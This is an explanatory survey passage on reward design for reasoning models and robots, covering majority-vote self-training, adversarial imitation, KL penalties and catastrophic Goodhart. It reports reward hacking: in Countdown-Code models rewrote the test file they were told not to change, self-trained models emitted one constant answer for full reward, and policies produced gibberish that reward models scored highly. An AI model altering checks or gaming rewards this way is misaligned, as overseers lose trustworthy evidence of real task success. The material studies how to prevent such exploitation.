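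Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar limit with the same sampler. On MATH-500, where their main base model solved 71% of problems, sharpening added about two percentage points. On the harder AIME competition problems, where the model solved about 10%, sharpening did no better overall than always taking the most probable token. They then generated responses with the base model, but substituted a GRPO-trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the GRPO model's 19.3%. The base model's most probable token was often wrong at those points, so making the model more confident in that token couldn't help.

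### When the most probable text is poor

Sharpening whole responses can also make a majority vote pick the wrong answer. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, each with a probability of 0.2, and one line with a probability of 0.4 leads to a wrong answer. A vote over many samples picks the correct answer, 60% to 40%. With α = 4, the wrong answer gets 84% of the vote, because sharpening increases the share of the single most probable line of reasoning before the answers are counted.

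Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) measured this effect on three models and three benchmarks in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Sharpening with α = 4 lowered the accuracy of an eight-way vote in seven of the nine model-benchmark combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In one setting they examined closely, the probability of a correct response tended to rise, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more. The typicality of an answer is therefore a different kind of evidence from the typicality of a text. Many independent routes can support an answer, whereas a text may be probable only because it is easy to predict.

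*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) compared crowdworkers' ratings of a language model's open-ended writing with the probability the model assigned to each sentence. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. The least probable sentences tended to be incoherent, and the most probable ones were often dull or repetitive.

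That experiment used GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, but something similar still happens with newer models. In 2026 experiments by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, sharpening raised the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Karan and Du found that a moderate α of 4 worked best in their tests. Very low probability is thus stronger evidence that a text is bad than very high probability is that a text is good.

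### Training on majority votes

If votes are usually right, they can replace the answer key in training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, tried this on the questions of a benchmark without using its answers. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
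4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the responses, and the process repeats with fresh ones.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority-vote answers raised its accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. After training, its average accuracy on a single attempt exceeded the original model's majority-vote accuracy. The labels come from the current model, so they can improve as it does. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so the model was not just memorizing its own answers.

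Other results were weaker. The same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

The AIME result is surprising because only 37% of the initial labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain it by noting that 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the label, and these correctly received a reward of zero even when the label was wrong.

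That figure makes the rewards look better than they were. When a question's label is wrong, only wrong responses earn a reward, so training on that question favors a wrong answer, however many other wrong responses correctly receive zero. The gains must come mainly from questions with correct labels and from better habits that carry over. Researchers still disagree about when such training works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which cites evidence that some reported gains came from benchmark questions in the model's earlier training data, or appeared even with meaningless rewards.

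### How training on votes collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran nearly the same method for longer and on larger sets of problems. At first their model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On a set of 17,000 difficult mathematics problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At the same time, the reward for agreeing with the majority and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because all its responses agreed.

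Other papers describe the same failure. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen model training on science questions correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0, as it did in all the other responses. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three more Qwen models.

Even without this shortcut, the method is biased. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most probable answer to a question drives that answer's probability toward 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. Drawing more responses makes the vote more stable but doesn't correct a wrong majority. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that such an error generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

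Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. They could stop training at the peak, which they could find using a labeled sample of 1% of the problems. They could train only on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority answer is more often right. Or they could take all the labels from votes by the original base model, which kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy.

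The success of fixed labels suggests a second condition. Typicality is evidence of quality only when the reference is fixed and the policy had no part in producing it. If the policy's own answers are the reference, the policy can make any answer typical by repeating it.

### Learning to reason from demonstrations

Expert demonstrations are another fixed reference, and many fields have plenty of them but no automatic check. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai and Provilkov, 2025) introduced a method called RARO for such fields. It resembles GAIL, but its discriminator, called the critic, is a language model that reasons before it decides. The critic compares an expert's answer to a question with the policy's answer, then picks the better one or declares a tie. It receives a reward for picking the expert's answer, and the policy receives one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both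 can receive a partial reward for a tie.

Cai and Provilkov added the comparison and the tie after a simpler critic, which judged one answer at a time, made training unstable. As the policy approaches the expert, that critic's accuracy falls toward chance, as happens with GAIL's discriminator. The comparison covers only the final answers, so the policy can develop its own way of reasoning toward them.

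RARO was tested on DeepMath (a collection of mathematics problems), poetry, and Countdown (a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24). The poetry score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. The middle column gives the best competing method that used no automatic check.

| Task and model size | Before training | Best alternative | RARO | Trained with a verifier |
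|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

RARO nearly matched a verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic, and closed about 60% of the gap on DeepMath with the larger model. The difference probably reflects how well the critic can check answers on its own. If it can detect that an expression doesn't equal 24, the most reliable way for the policy's answers to pass as an expert's is to be correct.

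A critic that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones has to rely on other differences, which may be why a model trained with Damani and colleagues' discriminator learned little more than the size of human edits. *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) reports mixed results with a discriminator on school mathematics. The discriminator's reward tended to rise with correctness, but the models it trained sometimes solved fewer problems than models that had imitated the worked solutions.

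RARO also shares a limitation of imitation. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, so a well-trained critic should still choose that answer even when the policy's is better but recognizably different. On the poetry task, the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated during training, and Cai and Provilkov report that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages.

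### When other players expect human behavior

In some tasks a typical action is better because it is typical. In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players write their orders secretly and reveal them together, and an attack often succeeds only if another player's army supports it. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to guess one another's intentions from the moves on the board. A clever move that nobody else understands may therefore get no support.

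Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built an agent for this version in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They first trained a model to imitate human players. Their agent then learned by playing against itself, and at each turn it looked for a policy that maximizes

expected score − λ KL(π‖π_human)

This method uses the KL penalty from earlier sections, with a model of human play as the reference. The weight λ varied, so the agent learned to expect that some players would follow human habits closely and others would depart from them in order to win. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the agent ranked first and third, and both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

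Success here doesn't require human players to be correct. Many conventions, like driving on the right, are arbitrary but useful because others follow them. A Go program, by contrast, needs no cooperation from its opponent, and AlphaGo Zero could do without any human games.

An earlier Diplomacy agent had also learned without human games. Bakhtin and colleagues reported in 2021 that its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that started from human data. Human play is therefore a useful reference in Diplomacy as long as the other players are people or programs that play like them.

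## The case for checking quality first and comparing only chosen features

In Diplomacy, unusually, resembling people helps a player win. In most tasks, success and resemblance are separate aims, and supporters of the fourth view would give each its own signal. An output would first have to accomplish the task, and resemblance to people in a few chosen properties would then influence how the policy accomplishes it.

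### A demonstrator who helps the imitator

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* contains an early version of this idea, Christiano's attempt to repair direct imitation. In his scheme, a person called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur both attempt a task that Arthur is learning. A second AI system called Eva, the discriminator, guesses who made each attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while always completing the task.

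This would help the block-stacking robot described earlier, which takes ten seconds where a person takes three. Hugh would take ten seconds too, so Eva could no longer recognize the robot by its speed, though she could still recognize it by a collapsed pile, because Hugh never leaves one. Nobody has to write a formula for success, since Hugh supplies the standard, but Eva must be able to tell success from failure.

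Training rewards Arthur only for passing as Hugh, not for any outcome in the world. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. If Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, because Hugh would not take it.

The scheme can teach only what Christiano calls the intersection of the two participants' abilities, meaning tasks that both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving. Hugh also has to understand what Eva looks for, and Christiano expects that Hugh may need a lot of help from AI assistants. A Go program trained this way could learn to play move 37 only if its demonstrator, with any such help, was willing to play it.

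### One reward for the task and another for the style

Animators had a practical reason to separate the two aims. A simulated character that earns reward only for reaching a target often gets there with jerky, unnatural movements, and nobody has a good formula for natural ones. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced *adversarial motion priors*, which use a discriminator to score style:

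reward = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

The task reward might measure how closely the character keeps to a target speed. For the style reward, a discriminator learns to tell the character's movements from recorded ones. Its only input is a feature map of two consecutive moments: the motion of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. The map contains no information about the task, so the same recordings can be used for many tasks.

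The characters learned behavior that no recording contained. One set of recordings showed people walking and people punching but nobody doing both, and the character learned to walk up to a target and punch it. Another character, trained with recordings of people getting up from the ground, began to tuck into a roll when it fell forward, which got it back on its feet sooner. The feature map may explain part of this, because a discriminator that receives only two moments at a time can't penalize a new sequence of familiar movements.

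The style reward still limited characters' performance when the recordings lacked something the task required. Peng and colleagues trained characters to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 meters per second and scored them from 0 to 1. Characters trained with recordings of walking, jogging and running scored 0.90, while those trained with running alone scored 0.63. Characters trained with walking alone scored 0.46 because they never learned to run.

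Their style reward equals 1 − (1 − D*)², where D* is again the ideal discriminator's output. If a character walks exactly as often as in the recordings, walking has D* = 0.5 and a style reward of 0.75. If no recording shows running, its style reward is zero. When the style and task rewards have equal weights, switching from walking to running increases the total reward only if it raises the task reward by more than 0.75.

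### When the recordings don't suit the task

Many later systems keep the weighted sum. *Manipulate as Human* (2025), which applies the method to robot arms, sets the balance by hand before training, and *DAMP* (2026) uses a weighted sum for humanoid walking. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) adds a second discriminator so that a fallen robot is compared with people getting up instead of people walking.

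Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, replaced the sum with a minimum standard. Their robot maximizes style on the condition that

task performance ≥ α × the best task performance found so far

The algorithm first trains on the task alone to get an initial estimate of the best performance. It then puts more weight on the task whenever performance falls below the minimum, and more on style otherwise. A robot arm ignored its demonstrations with α = 1, but with α = 0.8 it followed them closely and still met the minimum.

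The difference was largest where the demonstrations suited the task least. Wen and colleagues gave a humanoid robot recordings of movement on flat ground and had it cross stairs and stepping stones in simulation. With half the weight on style, the robot imitated well but failed on both. With the minimum standard, it performed about as well as a robot trained on the task alone and moved more like the recordings. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish useful features of a demonstration from harmful ones. It only limits how much the harmful ones can reduce performance.

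Recordings can also be natural but irrelevant to the situation. Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* that a humanoid should walk to a nearby target, run to a distant one and turn around for one behind it, but an ordinary motion prior compares it with the same recordings every time, which biases the policy toward the most frequent movements. They used the policy's own successes as evidence of which recordings suit each situation, and gave those recordings more weight in the reference. Performance improved on all five of their simulated tasks.

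A discriminator also lets a character imitate only some of the recordings, which doesn't suit animators who need an exact copy. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the discriminator the difference between the character and a particular recording at each moment. The discriminator's only example of good behavior is a difference of zero. This method produces accurate copies of acrobatic movements, but it wouldn't encourage a character to invent a roll.

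### Multiplying the two scores

Damani and colleagues brought the idea to language models with a method they call VARL, for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. It multiplies the two scores:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, 0 if it fails) × D(φ(output))

D is the discriminator's probability that a demonstrator produced the output, and φ is a feature map. An output that fails the quality check gets no reward, however human it looks. The discriminator's score matters only for outputs that pass, so the discriminator trains only on those and doesn't use capacity to recognize failures.

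The expected reward is the pass rate times the average discriminator score, D, among passing outputs. Damani and colleagues use D instead of AIRL's log ratio because the average log ratio is never positive, so a policy could raise its expected reward by passing less often. D lies between 0 and 1, so passing less often can't by itself raise the reward.

They tried VARL on three tasks, each with a different feature map.

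| Task | Check | What the discriminator sees | Result before | Result with VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Unit tests | The problem, the faulty program and the repaired one, without the model's reasoning | 50% repaired | 65% repaired |
| Story writing | A language model compares the story with a human one | A short description of plot, characters, coherence, style and originality | 2% wins | 22% wins |
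| Countdown-Code | Tests that the model is able to alter | The submitted files, without the model's reasoning | 20% truly solved | 60% truly solved |

In bug fixing, VARL was about as accurate as the model trained on the tests alone. That model had rewritten whole programs, while VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones.

The stories came from a collection of Reddit writing prompts. One language model judged them during training, and a stronger one, with different instructions, judged the final results. A model trained only on the judge's verdicts won slightly more comparisons than VARL, but its stories became alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix. A win rate of 22% is still low, since a model that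 wrote as well as the human authors would win half the time.

Countdown-Code is a version of the Countdown number puzzle with a built-in opportunity to cheat. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the tests. It is told not to change the tests, but training runs whatever version it returns. Another model, o4-mini, supplied the demonstrations, and it altered the tests in 10% of them.

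When trained on the tests alone, the model quickly abandoned the arithmetic and rewrote the test file. VARL also began to cheat around the 30th training step, but the cheating soon fell to almost nothing. VARL solved almost as many puzzles as a model trained with tests it couldn't alter.

### Why a KL penalty did not stop the cheating

Damani and colleagues also tried the usual alternative, which is to train a model to imitate the demonstrations and then use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to keep it close to that imitator. The hacking rate stayed above 96% at all three values of the penalty coefficient β they tried (0, 0.001 and 0.01), compared with 1% for VARL.

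Their explanation is that a KL penalty applies to each token, so a solution that cheats can have a small total penalty if most of its tokens are ordinary. Their discriminator judges the submitted files as a whole, so it can detect the altered tests directly.

That account is incomplete, because token-level divergences add up to the divergence between whole outputs. The size of the penalty matters more. Suppose the imitator cheated in 10% of its outputs, as the demonstrations did. A policy that always cheated could diverge from the imitator by as little as ln(10), or about 2.3. At β = 0.01, the strongest setting in the experiment, the penalty would be 0.023, while the reward for passing the tests is 1. Even at β = 0.2, the penalty would be only 0.46.

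A stronger penalty would slow the change but would not favor honest solutions. As with the four patches, the best policy under a reverse KL penalty keeps equally rewarded outputs to the same problem in their original proportions. When the imitator can hardly ever solve a puzzle, nearly all its passing outputs are cheats from the start.

Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them also worked badly on this task. A solution that cheats then earns at least 1 for passing, even if the discriminator scores it zero. An honest attempt that fails can't earn more than 1, so cheating never earns less than failing honestly. Multiplying the scores would give that same cheating solution zero. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, because small edits look human and the discriminator's score already guides the model toward them.

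### Overused behavior loses reward, good or bad

The ideal discriminator shows why cheating stops paying. The table gives its score for several behaviors that all pass the tests.

| Behavior | Share of demonstrations | Share of passing outputs | Score, D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, when common | 10% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Cheating, at the demonstrators' rate | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Cheating, when rare | 10% | 1% | 0.91 |
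| A correct method that is rare in the demonstrations | 1% | 90% | 0.01 |
| A correct method that the demonstrations lack | 0% | any | 0 |

When the policy cheats in 90% of its passing outputs, cheating scores 0.10 and honest solutions score 0.90. Damani and colleagues suggest that this happened after step 30, when cheating had become common enough to be a reliable sign that the model had written the output.

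But the same formula doesn't explain why cheating fell to 1%. When cheating makes up 10% of passing outputs, it scores the same as honest solutions, and below 10% it scores higher. An ideal discriminator would therefore push the rate back up toward 10%.

The training details may account for the difference. Half of the model outputs that the discriminator trains on are recent, and half come from a store of everything that has passed so far. If cheats made up 1% of the recent outputs and 19% of the store, they would make up 10% of the outputs the discriminator trains on. The discriminator also stops updating whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reaches 80%. Damani and colleagues didn't test which of these details mattered, and they say VARL won't always prevent reward hacking.

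A correct method loses reward in the same way, as the novel patch did under GAIL and AIRL. In the fourth row of the table, the correct method scores 0.01, a tenth of the score for cheating at the same rate. If the demonstrations don't include the method, it scores zero.

This weakens the claim that multiplication puts correctness first. Wrong outputs score zero, but a correct output that looks unusual enough scores almost zero too. In the fourth row, a familiar method would score 0.91 whenever it worked, so it would need to work only slightly more than 1% of the time to match, on average, a new method that always worked. The minimum standard that Wen and colleagues use for robots protects new methods better, since it limits how much performance a policy can lose by imitating familiar behavior. However, it doesn't reward a policy for using a new method when a familiar one does nearly as well.

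A narrower feature map could keep the discriminator from penalizing the correct patch for its novelty. If the discriminator's only input were the number of tokens an edit changed, the novel correct patch would score the same as any other patch of its size. In the bug-fixing experiment, though, the input was the entire repaired program, so the discriminator could have penalized an unusual method as well as an unusually large edit.

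### Were the rewritten programs worse?

Damani and colleagues argue that a repair that replaces a whole function can pass every test and still be of little use to a programmer. This is often true in large projects, where someone has to review each change and other code may depend on details the tests don't cover. The rewrites also violated the model's instructions.

However, the experiments measured only whether the programs passed the tests and how many tokens had changed. The programs were competition entries, which are usually short and stand alone, so a clean rewrite might have been easier to read than a patched original, but no programmer reviewed the repairs. The results show that VARL makes a model's edits as small as human ones without losing accuracy, but not whether the large edits were worse or only unusual.

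A direct test would show programmers pairs of working repairs, one small and one a complete rewrite, without telling them which method produced each. The programmers could say which they would accept, and the researchers could time the reviews and run additional tests not used in training. If programmers often preferred the rewrites, the discriminator would have been penalizing good work.

The case for resemblance is stronger for the stories. An ominous story may be excellent, but a model that gives more than half of its stories an ominous tone is less useful to someone who wants variety. Comparing distributions can detect this lack of variety even when every story is good by itself.

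### What the discriminator should see

A discriminator learns any difference that helps it classify, even one unrelated to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. GAIL with an early-stopping rule could teach an arm to lift a red block. GAIL did far worse when the scene also contained two irrelevant blocks, because the discriminator had memorized where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. The arm learned much better when its training attempts started from those same block positions. Changing the color of the gripper in the demonstrations also harmed learning.

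The problem gets worse as the policy improves. At first, the discriminator can recognize the arm by its clumsy movements. Once the arm lifts blocks as well as a person does, only irrelevant differences remain, and the reward depends on them.

Żołna and colleagues' remedy uses the first ten frames of each attempt, before the person or the arm has done much, so any difference between those frames must be irrelevant to skill. Whenever the discriminator sorts them at least as well as chance, training pushes it to unlearn whatever it relied on. In the task with extra blocks, this raised the reward from about 30 to about 180 out of a possible 200. The designers don't have to list every irrelevant feature, but they do have to find examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. That may be impossible for some tasks, since a finished patch, for example, has no opening frames.

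VARL had a similar problem with stories. When the discriminator read the full text, it relied heavily on length, the model's stories swung between long and short during training, and the judge's scores were lower. Replacing each story with a short description removed the length cue and made training steadier.

Leaving out too many features causes a different failure. When Peng and colleagues removed joint speeds from their feature map, a character that was supposed to roll tended to lie on the ground in a fixed pose. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Imitation* (Li, 2025) explains that with too few features, the policy imitates only the parts of the motion those features capture. But if there are too many, the discriminator distinguishes the policy's motion from the demonstrations so easily that every attempt scores about the same, and the policy cannot learn from the scores. The discriminator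 is also more sensitive to features with larger values, so developers who avoid setting reward weights by hand may set them unintentionally when they prepare the data.

The feature map also determines which exploits the discriminator can detect. In Countdown-Code, it could detect cheating because the map included the test file. If the map had kept only the solution file, the discriminator would have had to rely on indirect signs of the altered tests. But designers who suspect the test file don't need a discriminator, since a program can compare the returned file with the original and reject any change. A discriminator is more valuable against exploits nobody has anticipated, but designers can't know which features to keep for those.

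## Does closeness to a reference keep exploitation out?

Designers can limit a policy's overall distance from a reference without choosing features, because any behavior the reference almost never produces counts as distant. They usually use a KL penalty or a fixed KL budget, and researchers disagree about how much exploitation either one prevents.

### How much a KL budget allows

Suppose an exploit has probability ρ under the reference. A policy that raises this to q, and keeps everything else in the same proportions, has a KL divergence from the reference of

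q ln(q/ρ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ρ))

The unit is the *nat*, meaning that the logarithms are natural. Because KL is an average over the policy's behavior, a policy can make a rare act many times more likely while adding little to the total KL, provided the act stays fairly uncommon.

The table shows how common a one-in-a-million exploit can become under three kinds of limit. The *Rényi divergence* of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The last column is for a limit on the logarithm of the largest ratio of any behavior's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. A quantilizer imposes this kind of limit.

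| Limit | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

A KL limit of 1 nat allows the exploit to become about 95,000 times as common, while a 1-nat limit on the largest log-ratio allows it to become only 2.7 times as common. A KL limit keeps an exploit rare only if the limit is small compared with ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the exploit's probability under the reference. Here ln(1/ρ) is 13.8. Whether optimization makes the exploit this common depends on how much the exploit increases the reward.

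### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of quality and an error. Its results depend on how often the error is extremely large. If the error is *light-tailed*, as in a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially as that size grows, while if it is *heavy-tailed*, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example, since a single day's return can outweigh those of years of ordinary days.

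With light tails, loosening the penalty can help. Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The best policy under a KL penalty then raises the average of each by 1/β, so quality always accounts for half of the gain in the proxy, which is their sum. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 increases the gain in quality from 5 to 10 and the gain in the proxy from 10 to 20. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

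The result is very different when the error has heavy tails. Suppose the error is independent of quality and exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. A policy can then produce outputs with errors above some threshold t slightly more often. Each row below describes a policy that gains about 100 points of proxy reward this way. The last column gives the largest possible gain at the same KL if the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

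| Threshold | Share of the policy's outputs above it | KL from reference | Most a normal error could yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.061 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.00084 | 0.04 |

The policy in the bottom row differs from the reference in one output out of 20,000. Its quality is no better than the reference's, because it selects outputs only for their errors. A higher threshold would give the same gain for less KL, or a larger gain for the same KL. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible with any heavy-tailed proxy reward and call the result catastrophic Goodhart. No value of β prevents it. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, fails because Z is infinite.

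The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, KL and reward are more likely to grow together, which could still raise quality. They are more worried about training that caps KL at a fixed value. Once the proxy reward is large, they argue, a policy can gain more reward within the cap by making its rare exploits more extreme and neglecting the quality of its other outputs. Catastrophic Goodhart can't happen when the reward is bounded, as with a test suite that gives only 0 or 1.

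Light-tailed errors aren't enough by themselves to prevent exploitation, however. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, a proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. If developers keep only the outputs with the highest scores, they end up with middling outputs whose scores are much too high, and average quality returns to where it started. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and quality explains why true reward eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

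### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token strings. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but random strings represent a language model's output poorly.

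A sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about anything much rarer than one in 16,000, so they also used an optimizer to search for high-scoring text. The chat model assigned a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ to the highest-scoring text the optimizer found. Producing that text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a policy could raise the average reward far more by favoring the better responses among those it already writes.

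Later researchers mostly agree about ordinary responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that widely used open reward models still often look roughly light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the reward tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and called a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. Under Kwa and colleagues' definition, no bounded reward has a heavy tail. The *Best-of-Tails* measurements show that the shape of the reward distribution varies a lot between prompts, which a pooled sample can hide, but they don't show that catastrophic Goodhart is likely.

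Stronger searches find larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained policies without a KL penalty to produce gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at 33.6 and 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5. Random tokens scored below zero, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to all nonsense. These results still don't establish a heavy tail, because that depends on how a text's score compares with its improbability. If an ordinary model would write the gibberish with a probability as low as e⁻¹³⁴⁰, a moderate KL penalty would outweigh the gain in reward.

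All these studies measured the reward, but the theorem's conclusion about quality depends on the error. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed reward good evidence of a light-tailed error, though not proof.

### Penalizing large ratios

If rewards did have heavy tails, a penalty that grows faster with the ratio between policy and reference should be safer. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also bounds the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

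They tested this by creating heavy tails artificially. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small reward model's scores, first raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but greatly exaggerates the extremes. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and leveled off.

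In a second experiment, a policy was optimized to find a reward model's weaknesses. The reward model's scores developed a heavier upper tail under a KL penalty than under Rényi penalties. This matters for the earlier measurements because a reward that looks light-tailed on the reference's own outputs can produce extreme scores once a policy is optimized to find them.

The comparison favors the Rényi penalties, though, because Zhang, Li and colleagues gave every penalty a coefficient of 1. Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL, so those penalties were stricter. They may simply have stopped the policies before quality started to fall. A sweep over coefficients would show whether the kind of divergence mattered or only the strength of the penalty.

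### When the reference is only a model of trusted behavior

So far the reference has been a fixed distribution that developers trust. In practice, it is usually a model trained to predict human behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that using such a model as the reference can make the KL limit ineffective (*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, 2024).

Suppose a trusted programmer never alters tests, and a model trained to predict the programmer gives that act a probability of 0.0003. The model is an excellent predictor, because training has made the KL divergence of the programmer from the model small, at only 0.0003. A policy that always alters the tests has a divergence of 8.11 from the model, and the limit applies to this divergence. But safety depends on the policy's divergence from the programmer, which is infinite.

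A careful predictor can't set such probabilities to zero. In one model of the programmer, the programmer always repairs code honestly. A second model is identical until some simple event that has never happened before, after which the programmer alters the tests every time. Both models make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of past data favors the first. A Bayesian imitator can give the first more weight only because it is simpler. If the second model takes 20 more bits to write down, it gets about a millionth of the first model's weight. A policy that follows the second model after the event has a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 × ln(2), or 13.9 nats, no matter how many actions it then takes.

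The theorem generalizes this argument to an idealized imitator that considers every computable model and gives shorter programs more weight:

KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

Here ξ is the imitator and π is a policy whose expected score is above v, where v can be any target below the best achievable score. K is the length of the shortest program that specifies its argument. The formula applies K to the scoring function U, the unprecedented event E, and the product of v and the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers a small amount of extra code. Once something simple and new happens, a nearly optimal policy exists whose total KL divergence from the imitator is about the length of a short description.

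The bound doesn't depend on what the trusted people are like or how long the agent acts. More training data helps only by covering more of the simple events, so that the simplest event not yet seen takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that even enormous datasets lack.

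This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that pure imitators are probably safe. Without optimization, the imitator in the example would follow the second model about one time in a million, but an optimizer searches for that behavior and makes it the usual one.

Replacing KL with another measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize the flawed score. This is true even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A KL limit, unlike a limit on total variation, rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

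### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model that was nearly state of the art when they chose it. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher according to how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the researchers built a total KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy's architecture.

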